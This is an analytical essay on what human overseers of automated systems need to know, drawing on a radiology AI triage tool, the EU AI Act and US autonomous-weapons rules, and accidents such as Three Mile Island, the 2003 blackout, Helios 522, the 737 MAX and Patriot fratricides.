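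Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault. For example, if a tank leaks two litres a second, a controller that holds the water level steady will open the inlet valve to make up for the loss, so that ten litres a second flow in while eight leave through the outlet. A display of the level shows nothing wrong, but a display that compares the two flows with the change in level shows that two litres a second are missing. The designer doesn't have to foresee a leak, because any fault that upsets this balance shows up in the same way. A broken flow sensor would produce the same discrepancy, so the operator still has to find the cause.

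The method needs a measurement of each quantity and a law that connects the quantities. No conservation law applies to a benefits claim, so a designer who applies the method to office work has to look for weaker regularities.

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model sets out what an automated system should display about itself. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it in 2014 for soldiers who supervise robots and software agents. Its three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness, cover the system's current goal, plan and actions; its reasons and constraints; and its predictions, with their uncertainty. A driverless delivery vehicle, for example, might show that it is turning left because the planned road is closed, and that it will probably arrive six minutes late, though it has no recent traffic data for the new route.

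In an experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles, Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that operators made better choices between an agent's proposed plans when they saw more of these levels, with no measured increase in workload. Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations and transparency do not guarantee understanding. The model is also limited because all its information comes from the system, which better displays cannot change. A vehicle with a wrong map will show a clear plan, good reasons and a confident prediction, all based on that map.

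### A tool that flags bleeding in head scans

A hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. In the arrangement Gaube and colleagues describe, the scanner sends the images to the tool, which returns a flag for a suspected bleed, a probability score and a highlighted region. Flagged scans move up the radiologists' queue. A radiologist reads each scan, writes the report and may override the tool.

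The radiologist can reject a flag or decide that a scan without a flag is urgent. The second is harder because nothing on the screen prompts it. A goal-directed analysis would start with the goal that no patient with a bleed waits too long, and then move to the decision whether to move this unflagged scan up the queue. To make that decision, the radiologist has to perceive that the patient fell an hour ago, takes blood-thinning drugs and is now drowsy. They also have to understand that these facts make a bleed likely despite the missing flag, and foresee that at the present pace nobody will read the scan for two hours.

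The radiologist also needs to know why a scan has no flag. The tool may have examined the scan and found nothing, or it may never have received the scan, which Gaube and colleagues count among the tool's technical failures. The reasoning from the leaking tank applies here, since every scan sent to the tool should return a result. If the scanner has sent 212 scans and the tool has returned 209 results, three are missing, whatever the reason.

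How often a flag is wrong depends on the patients as well as the tool. Suppose the tool flags 90 per cent of the scans with a bleed and 5 per cent of those without. Among 10,000 emergency patients, 1,000 have a bleed. The tool flags 900 of these and 450 of the others, so 33 per cent of the flags are wrong. Among 10,000 outpatients, only 100 have a bleed. The tool flags 90 of these and 495 of the others, so 85 per cent of the flags are wrong.

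The tool misses a bleed in 100 of the 8,650 emergency patients it doesn't flag (1.2 per cent) and in 10 of the 9,415 outpatients it doesn't flag (0.1 per cent). If a missed bleed does a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary second reading, and a second reading finds what the tool missed, then a second reading is worthwhile when the probability of a bleed is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Every unflagged emergency scan is therefore worth reading again, but an unflagged outpatient scan is not, unless something else about the patient raises the probability above that threshold. A radiologist who knows only the tool's general accuracy cannot work out which unflagged scans to read again.

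The overseer also has to know what an override could do. Suppose a patient arrives with sudden weakness on one side, which may come from a clot or a bleed. Clot-dissolving drugs can help if it's a clot but kill if it's a bleed, and doctors generally give them only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. A bleeding patient may get the drug if the radiologist wrongly rejects the system's flag for a bleed, and a patient with a clot may go without it if the radiologist wrongly accepts one. Neither choice is safe by default, and asking for a second opinion uses up some of the time available for treatment.

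The radiologist's own reading of the scan is only partly independent of the tool's, because both rely on the same images. It is a good check when the tool has misread clear images, for example by mistaking a calcium deposit for blood, but a much weaker one when the images are at fault because the patient moved or somebody filed the scan under the wrong name. The doctor at the bedside, an earlier scan or a repeat scan can reveal those errors.

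The table gives the sources for each item. The delays are orders of magnitude and vary between hospitals.

| What the radiologist has to know | Source | Delay | Independent of the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the patient | Doctor at the bedside; patient record | Minutes, if somebody answers | Yes, unless the tool also uses the record |
| State of the brain | Own reading of the scan | Minutes, once the radiologist opens it | Only in judgement, because the images are the same |
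| | Earlier scan or repeat scan | Minutes for an earlier one, longer for a repeat | Yes |
| Whether the tool processed this scan | Tool's status message | Seconds | No |
| | Count of scans sent and results returned | Minutes | Yes for the number sent, if it comes from the scanner |
| Which images the tool used, and their quality | File details and the images | Seconds to minutes | No, because the tool used them too |
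| How often flags and missing flags are wrong for such patients | Provider's test results | Available at once, but possibly years old | No |
| | Hospital's audit against final diagnoses | Weeks to months | Yes, if auditors also check unflagged scans |
| What an override would cause | Stroke and neurosurgery teams; treatment protocols | Minutes | Yes |
| Time left to act | Patient or family, for when symptoms began | Minutes | Yes |
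| | Queue, for when somebody will read the scan | Seconds | No, because the tool sets the order |

Most of the information a radiologist can get within seconds comes from the tool, while getting independent information usually requires a phone call, another scan or an audit. A radiologist under time pressure will therefore tend to check the tool's output against other information from the same tool, unless the hospital puts some independent information on the screen beforehand, such as the patient's symptoms and the latest audit figures for similar patients.

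### One scan, many scans, and the rules

The table is for the person judging a single scan. Gaube and colleagues assign two more kinds of oversight to other people, who need different information about the same tool.

Senior radiologists and safety staff look for trends. Suppose the tool normally flags 13.5 per cent of emergency scans, as in the example, and a scanner software update raises this to 18 per cent. A radiologist who reads 20 scans in a shift will see three or four flags instead of two or three. That is well within ordinary variation, so the radiologist can't be expected to notice the change. In a department that reads 1,500 scans a month, flags will rise from about 200 to 270. That increase is roughly five times the standard deviation, so it will be obvious to anyone watching the monthly figures.

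The person watching trends still has to know why the figure moved. A rise could reflect an icy month with more head injuries. To find the cause, they need confirmed diagnoses and the dates of updates and protocol changes. Gaube and colleagues also suggest watching processing times, support tickets and clusters of overrides. Override counts are hard to interpret. If radiologists start accepting whatever the tool returns, overrides fall and the tool appears to have improved. Having somebody read a sample of scans without seeing the tool's output would guard against this.

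Averages can also hide errors. A tool that does worse on patients who have had brain surgery may look fine when results are averaged across a whole department. Someone who watches trends therefore needs separate results for different groups of patients, but has little need for details about individual patients except to explain an error.

A compliance officer checks whether the hospital is using the tool as its approval and contract allow. To do this, the officer needs to know the approved uses, the certified performance, audit findings and reports of harm. If the regulator has approved the tool for adults only and the children's ward has begun to use it, the officer has grounds to intervene even if every result so far has been right. The officer often learns of events late, through reports from the other overseers. If a radiologist corrects an error without reporting it, that patient is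 protected, but neither the safety staff nor the compliance officer learns of the error.

Authority also differs by role. The radiologist can override a result, the safety staff can restrict or suspend the tool, and those responsible for compliance can require retraining or withdraw approval. Someone who has more than one of these roles needs the information for each.

### What the EU AI Act requires

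The AI Act divides the work of informing an overseer between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a tax authority, uses it. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, lists what the provider must disclose to the deployer in the instructions for use. The Commission's *Article 14* page covers what the overseer must be able to understand and do, and its *Article 26* page covers the deployer's duties. The table compares the three articles' express requirements with the six items.

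| Item | Provider must disclose (Article 13) | Overseer must be able to (Article 14) | Deployer must supply (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | – | – | – |
| What the system is doing | How to interpret the output | Monitor operation and detect anomalies | Monitoring according to the instructions |
| Data used | Specifications for input data, when appropriate | – | Relevant and representative input data, where it controls them; logs for at least six months |
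| Error rate | Tested accuracy, what may affect it and, when appropriate, results for particular groups | Understand capacities and limitations | – |
| Effects of intervening | The oversight measures | Disregard or reverse the output; halt the system in a safe state | – |
| Time left | – | – | – |

Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

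The Act is most specific about error rates. A hospital that bought the scan tool would learn the tool's tested accuracy and the conditions that reduce it. But the overseer needs to know what share of the tool's flags are wrong among the hospital's own patients, and a provider cannot know this in advance. The hospital has to work it out from its own results. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the tool but doesn't expressly require it to give the findings to the radiologists.

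The provisions on data cover data in general, so a deployer may have representative input data and still process one file with a wrong address. No provision requires the overseer's screen to show where the data in a particular case came from or how old it is. The logs may contain this information, but they are more useful for reviewing a decision afterwards than for a decision under way.

None of the three articles expressly requires anyone to give the overseer evidence from outside the system. The closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera with a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, but both could be looking at the same two photographs. EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it treats the requirement as disproportionate.

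The articles omit the time left to act and, apart from the safe halt, the effects of an override. An overseer could have everything the articles list and still not know that rejecting the flag will send a patient for clot-dissolving treatment, or that the decision is due in ten minutes.

One defence of the drafting is that the same articles cover exam grading, border control and brain scans, and no detailed list would suit them all. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that fit the risk and the context. A court or a standards body could interpret those words, or the "necessary support" that the deployer must provide, as requiring the missing items. Until one does, an employer would do better to carry out a task analysis.

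None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as decisions on public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 26. It does change a more general duty on staff knowledge, so that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

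The rules for the scan tool are less settled. Under the amended Act, the Commission may limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to products where sector-specific law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital's duties would remain. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 that would exempt medical devices from nearly all of the AI Act. If legislators adopt it, the radiologist's right to information will depend mainly on medical device law.

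### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's latest revision to January 2023, but that version may be about to change or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and the 90 days ran out on 3 September.

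Under the 2023 version, a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have an interface they can readily understand after training, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Their training must cover the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it. These requirements roughly match Article 14's requirements on understanding and control.

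The directive's requirements on time go further than the AI Act's. A weapon must complete an engagement within the period and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. The limit applies to the weapon, so it protects against one that keeps attacking after circumstances have changed, but it doesn't ensure that an operator with thirty seconds to veto a shot knows how much time is left.

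Like the AI Act, the directive does not list what the person must know about the case, which here is the target. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that commanders and operators must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Operators can fulfill those duties only if they can find out what the target is. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as part of an autonomous weapon. An officer who approves targets from such software would need to know which sensors each target came from, how old the data are, and whether any source outside the software confirms the target.

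## Instruments and alarms that hid the problem from the operator

Officers who approve targets from a screen depend on sensors and software, as do reactor operators, grid controllers and pilots. A sensor measures something, software turns the measurement into a reading or an alarm, and the operator must notice and interpret the result. In each of the accidents below, at least one of these steps failed while the operators still had a control that could have prevented most of the damage.

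### A light that showed the command

Early on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened automatically to let steam out. When the pressure fell again, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal.

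The light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, but the operators took it as evidence that the valve was closed.

This belief led the operators to override a correct automated decision. Emergency pumps had started by themselves and were forcing water into the cooling system. When the water level rose in the tank below the open valve, the operators cut the pumps back because their training had warned them against overfilling that tank. No instrument directly measured how much water covered the reactor core.

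The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on a local watchdog group's website. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The operators could have kept the accident minor by either closing a backup valve in the same line or leaving the pumps running. The high temperature in the pipe downstream of the valve was another clue, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so they were used to high readings there.

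The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterwards required plants to show the actual state of such valves, using either a position sensor on the valve or a flow sensor in its discharge pipe. Each valve needs a sensor, wiring from inside the reactor building and regular testing, whereas cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. Because a sensor can also fail, displaying the command and the measured position side by side helps. An operator who sees a "closed" command next to an "open" reading knows that something is wrong, even without knowing whether the fault is in the valve or the sensor.

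### Alarms that stopped without warning

Control room operators watching hundreds of power lines rely on alarms, and they take silence as a sign that the lines are working. Suppose that on a hot afternoon there is a 5 per cent chance of losing a major line within the hour, and that working alarms report 99 of every 100 losses. After an hour without an alarm, the chance that a line is down is only about 0.05 per cent. If the alarm software has crashed, the silence gives no information about the lines, and the chance is still 5 per cent.

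On 14 August 2003, the alarm and logging software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at about 14:14, according to BTW Media's summary of the official chronology. The company lost its first major line to contact with a tree at 15:05:41. Over about the next hour, more lines failed and voltage fell, until the failure became an uncontrollable blackout across eight US states and part of Canada. The operators had some 50 minutes to discover the alarm failure before they lost the first line, and then about an hour to act, but they took well over an hour to realise that the alarms had failed.

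The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the official inquiry's final report concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. This would have cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, and an operator would be unlikely to do that while the screens showed normal conditions.

The operators also had information from sources other than the alarms. At 13:13, an hour before the software failed, a FirstEnergy operator was worried about low voltage and asking for support, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a shared line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for it. The missing alarm made this independent report look less credible than it was.

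The regional grid operator could have provided a second check, but one of its monitoring tools, which updated its data every five minutes, was not working. Someone had serviced the tool and had not properly restored it. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* quotes the inquiry's finding that the analyst, "thinking the system had been successfully restored", went to lunch.

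*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report for NERC, the body that coordinated grid reliability in North America, blames decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That fairly explains why the lines failed, but the alarm failure helps explain why nobody disconnected customers during the hour when doing so would still have worked.

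A simple remedy is to have the alarm software send a signal every few seconds to a separate timer, which sounds its own alarm when the signals stop. Since 2018, US reliability rules have required control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. The software is cheap, and most of the expense is in testing the monitor and keeping it independent of the system it checks. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

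The Boeing 737 shows why alarms need testing. A horn warns its pilots when the air in the cabin becomes too thin. After a crew lost cabin pressure and heard no warning, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a second pressure switch to trigger the horn, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2012). Nine years later, it ordered airlines to test both switches repeatedly because both could fail. The order affected 2,502 aircraft in the United States and 9,315 worldwide, according to AIN's *FAA Calls For Boeing 737 Cabin Pressure Switch Inspections* (2021).

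A second switch gives less protection than it seems to if nobody checks the first. Suppose each switch fails independently, without any sign, about once in 100,000 flight hours. With a test every 2,000 hours, both switches will have failed about 0.013 per cent of the time. If nobody tests them over an aircraft's first 50,000 hours, both will have failed for almost 6 per cent of that time.

### One horn with two meanings

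The 737's horn worked on Helios Airways Flight 522, but the aircraft used the same sound for two problems. On the ground, it meant that the pilots had not set up the aircraft correctly for take-off. In flight, it meant that the cabin pressure had dropped to the level found at 10,000 feet.

On the night before a Helios Airways flight left Cyprus on 14 August 2005, an engineer tested the cabin for leaks, which required him to switch the pressurisation system from automatic to manual. He later stated that he had switched it back, but *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's air accident investigators, the AAIASB, concludes that it stayed in manual. The maintenance instructions told engineers to return the aircraft to its "initial condition" without mentioning this switch.

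The pilots then missed the setting in three sets of checks. A green light showed that the system was in manual, but pilots don't associate green with trouble. The checklist also combined air conditioning and pressurisation in one item, to which the pilot answered "set". Many pilots told the investigators informally that they had checked only the altitude settings before giving this answer.

The horn sounded at 06:12:38 UTC, five minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 12,040 feet. The crew should have put on their oxygen masks and stopped the climb. Instead, they briefly disengaged the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, as pilots would for a take-off warning, and then let the aircraft keep climbing. The captain radioed the airline to report a take-off configuration warning. His last transmission ended at 06:20:21, at 28,900 feet, and lack of oxygen disabled both pilots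 some time after that. They had at least 7 minutes and 43 seconds to act, though their ability to think was probably failing during that time.

AAIASB acknowledges that the mistake looks irrational in hindsight, because a take-off warning cannot sound in flight. But most pilots hear this horn only in connection with take-off, and few ever face a pressurisation problem outside training. The investigators thought that the loud, unexpected noise had triggered a practised reaction before the pilots worked out what it meant.

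Other signals also had more than one meaning. A general caution light came on at about 17,000 feet. It could have indicated either poor cooling of the electronic equipment or the release of the passengers' oxygen masks, and both happened at about that time. The pilots seem to have noticed only the cooling problem. They left the light on for 53 seconds, so it could not come on again to alert them to the release of the masks. The indicators for the cooling fans were labelled OFF and lit up when a fan failed. When the captain told an engineer on the ground that the cooling lights were off, the engineer thought he meant they were unlit, which was normal.

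That engineer had done the leak test. He told police five days later that he had asked the captain to confirm that pressurisation was set to automatic, and that the captain had replied by asking where the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment were. If so, the captain heard the right question while he could still act on it. The evidence is weak, because nobody recorded the conversation and the engineer's first written statement, made just after the accident, doesn't mention the question.

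The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* says the horn stopped only 44 seconds before impact.

Boeing had received several warnings about the horn before the Helios accident. In 2001 the crew of a 737 in Norway took it for a false take-off warning and pulled its circuit breaker to silence it. Norwegian investigators asked for a review of the shared sound and the lack of a warning light. Boeing replied in December 2002 that the horn had not changed since the first 737 in 1967 and that it was considering an optional message display. In June 2003 it told Irish investigators, who had also recommended a light, that it had no plans to offer one. NASA's confidential reporting service for pilots sent Boeing an alert about the same confusion eight months before the accident.

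In Boeing's defence, its figures showed fewer reports of air conditioning and pressurisation problems per million departures for the 737 (2.7) than for the older 727 (8.5). These figures do not measure how often crews misunderstood the warning.

The eventual remedy was a separate light for each meaning. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Model 737-100, -200, -200C, -300, -400* (2011) estimated the cost at $4,438 per aircraft ($2,738 for parts and $1,700 for 20 hours' labour), or about $3.3 million for the 741 aircraft on the US register. Continental Airlines objected that the work would take 50 hours during a major overhaul, or 120 hours if it had to take an aircraft out of service specially. It said the five days out of service would lose $220,000 in revenue, about fifty times the FAA's estimate per aircraft. The airline asked for 60 months so that it could do the work during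 scheduled overhauls, but the FAA allowed only 36.

That rule took effect in March 2011, more than five years after the accident. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company* (2013) applied a similar rule to newer models. FAA (2025) later warned that a wiring error on some aircraft equipped for high-altitude airports could turn the new lights on when nothing was wrong.

### Software that the pilots had not heard of

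The Helios pilots had learned both meanings of the horn, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that their aircraft contained software that would push its nose down. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor crew training included MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

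On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots saw conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and the control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again after each correction. Two cutout switches between the pilots' seats would have disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. The pilots did not use them, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

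Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. The switches were meant for a stabiliser that kept moving, and pilots practised for that fault, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for several seconds, stopped when a pilot corrected it and then began again. A warning that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software bug had disabled it on Lion Air's aircraft.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. According to the official findings reprinted by AirInsight, they "eventually observed and recognized" that the stabiliser was moving by itself. They used the cutout switches and completed the flight. But their captain reported only the faults that had appeared on his display. He didn't mention the shaking column, the dropping nose or the use of the switches, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing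 737 Max design, certification* (2019). The maintenance engineer therefore didn't realise how serious the fault was, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had dealt with it.

Describing MCAS in the manual would have cost very little, but regulators might then have imposed expensive requirements. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to keep the differences between the MAX and earlier models small.

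Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but this was not enough to prevent a second MAX from crashing in Ethiopia about four months later, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that the pilots did use the cutout switches to disconnect the system. This did not give them back control of the aircraft, because at the speed they were flying they could not move the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They turned the electric motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

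When US regulators cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, they required software that compares both sensors and limits how often MCAS can act. They also required a working disagreement warning, new checklists and simulator training.

### More alarms than anyone can read

Besides lacking a warning, the Lion Air pilots had to look for the cause while dealing with several other warnings. At Three Mile Island, investigators for the President's Commission counted more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, decide what it means and respond, 100 alarms take 50 minutes. The computer that printed the alarms fell well over an hour behind.

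Alarm-management standards now set limits on such floods. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for process plants, about 150 alarms a day per operator is very likely acceptable and about 300 is the most an operator can manage, which average roughly one and two every ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1 per cent of its time in one. If four people had split the alarms at Three Mile Island equally, each would still have had at least 25.

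The standard also recommends fewer than five stale alarms, meaning alarms that have stayed on for more than a day. According to the President's Commission, a shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. A new alarm is harder to find among dozens that are always on. Tags marking out-of-service equipment also hung from the control room's panels, and one covered the indicator light of a valve in the emergency water supply.

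Reducing the number of alarms requires staff time more than equipment. Engineers and operators review each alarm, remove any that require no action, rank the rest, and program the system to suppress those that follow predictably from a known event, such as a pump's low-flow alarm when somebody has switched the pump off. If four people spend ten minutes on each of 4,000 alarms, the review takes about 2,700 person-hours. A suppressed alarm may turn out to be the important one, so operators need a way to see which alarms the system is suppressing.

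### Would better-trained crews have coped?

Some pilots argue that a competent crew would have survived despite the design's faults. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*, written by a pilot, argues that the crew could have survived by reducing thrust, leaving the flaps alone and returning to land, or by using the cutout switches. It also blames the airline for hiring and training cheaply, and Boeing for relying on a single sensor.

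The previous night's flight supports him, since its crew faced the same fault with no more information about MCAS. However, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them, and they still took time to recognise the problem. According to AirInsight's reprint, the Indonesian investigators concluded that relying on trained crews to carry out the right procedure from memory had been inappropriate. More practice with the cutout switches might have saved Flight 610, but instructors could not have taught pilots to recognise software that the manual left out.

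The Helios pilots were experienced, with 16,900 flying hours for the captain and 7,549 for the first officer. But instructors had repeatedly criticised the first officer's use of checklists, and AAIASB found that these remarks helped to explain the crew's omissions. It also faulted the checklists themselves and the use of one sound for two warnings.

According to Boeing's records, crews often did recognise the horn. It sounded in 74 pressurisation incidents on 737s between 1998 and 2004, and in 45 of them the passengers' masks never dropped, which suggests that the crews acted before the cabin reached 14,000 feet. In some of the other 29, the pressure may have fallen too fast for any crew to keep the masks from dropping. Masks dropped in a smaller share of incidents after Boeing began revising its procedures, so better instructions probably helped. In May 2005 Boeing also approved a training-manual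 section on telling the two warnings apart, which was due to reach airlines that October, two months after the accident.

Better training would probably have made a large difference at Three Mile Island. Other readings contradicted the valve light, and operators who understood them could have closed the backup valve much sooner. The President's Commission called the operators' training deficient but, as Physics Today reported at the time, did not hold them entirely to blame. It listed unclear procedures, poor control-room design and the failure to learn from earlier incidents among the reasons for their actions.

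An overseer therefore needs less training when better displays make the correct response obvious. In May 2025 the cabin altitude warning sounded on a 737 approaching Edinburgh. The UK's AAIB reports that the crew put on their masks and made an emergency descent, and that the commander found both air-conditioning switches off only after the aircraft had levelled out. An aircraft of that model should by then have had both the separate warning light and the revised checklist, so the incident cannot show which of them helped. But the pilots, like the person who stops the factory robot, did not need to know the cause to respond correctly.

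## Air defence: authority to hold fire without knowing the target

Unlike the Edinburgh pilots, an air defence crew has no response that is right whatever the object on the radar turns out to be. If it is an enemy missile, holding fire may kill the people it is aimed at, but if it is a returning friendly aircraft, shooting may kill its crew. Whoever has the authority to hold fire must therefore know what the object is, often within a minute or two.

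### How an engagement runs

A radar detects and follows an object, producing a track of its position, speed and height. Software labels the track by comparing it with stored criteria for aircraft and various kinds of missile. Operators then check whether the object is friendly.

A battery or ship can use identification friend or foe (IFF) to check whether an aircraft is friendly. It transmits a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or the challenger's own equipment may fail to receive or display the reply.

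Operators can also use a data link, a radio network on which ships, aircraft and ground units exchange tracks. US and allied forces use one called Link 16. Aircraft on the network report their own identity and position, so an operator can match a radar track to a friendly aircraft even when IFF fails. The combined tracks form a shared air picture. Much of it comes from other units' sensors, which gives a single battery information independent of its own.

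The last step before firing is human consent, which *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes for Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. An operator must approve firing in semi-automatic mode but can only veto it in automatic mode. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

All of this takes time. Suppose a cruise missile flies at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar first detects it 30 kilometres away. It will arrive in 100 seconds. The ship wants to hit it 12 kilometres out, which leaves room for another attempt, and its interceptor averages 800 metres a second. The crew must then launch within 45 seconds of detection. They might spend the time like this:

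| Step | Seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Radar forms a steady track | 5 | 5 |
| Software classifies the track | 5 | 10 |
| Operators challenge it by IFF, more than once | 5 | 15 |
| Operators compare it with the shared air picture | 10 | 25 |
| Operators ask another unit about it by radio | 15 | 40 |
| Commander decides and the crew launches | 5 | 45 |

The durations are invented, but they show how little a crew can check in the time available. This crew has time to ask one question by radio. Ballistic missiles are much faster, and Hawley considers intercepting them too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step.

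### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot in 2003

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises the loss of a British Tornado during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait guarded by a Patriot battery. The leading aircraft landed safely. The Patriot system classified the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working, so the operators received no reply identifying it as friendly. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both crew members.

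The Royal Air Force's inquiry criticised the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider view of the airspace. Shukla adds that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area, and that a deliberate pause might have given the software time to correct its label or the crew time to check the track by other means. A pause is dangerous if the missile is real, but a crew that knew how unlikely this was could reasonably have taken that risk.

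After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired at anything. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby, which allowed the system to stay in automatic mode without firing. This precaution contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
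2. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the place where the ballistic missile should have been. It found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

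The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He still had the authority to withhold fire, but because he was unaware of the mode, he could not tell that his order would give up that authority.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director for not aborting the interceptor after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. His objection is persuasive because, to abort in time, the director would have had to realise while the interceptor was in flight that his order had caused a launch and that the ballistic missile did not exist.

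The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls in Patriot's performance:

- IFF worked very poorly. Training exercises had shown the same problem many times, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- There was no adequate shared air picture. The communication links and the means of matching tracks from different sensors were lacking. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters.
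- The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, so poor identification also endangered Patriot crews. Yet Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The panel wanted more human control, but it also called the missile defence a substantial success.

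### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Those nine engagements took place over 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At that ratio, even a very low rate of misclassification produces many false missiles compared with the number of real ones. The rates below are illustrative:

| Friendly sorties that look like a missile | False missiles | Real missiles | Share of missile labels that are false |
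|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

Software that correctly classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly sorties would therefore still be wrong in almost a third of its missile reports.

The error rate per observation had to be lower still, because some 60 Patriot units were watching and many sorties must have passed several of them. The Defense Science Board estimates that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If there were four million, the software could make at most one mistake per million observations to produce no more than four false missiles.

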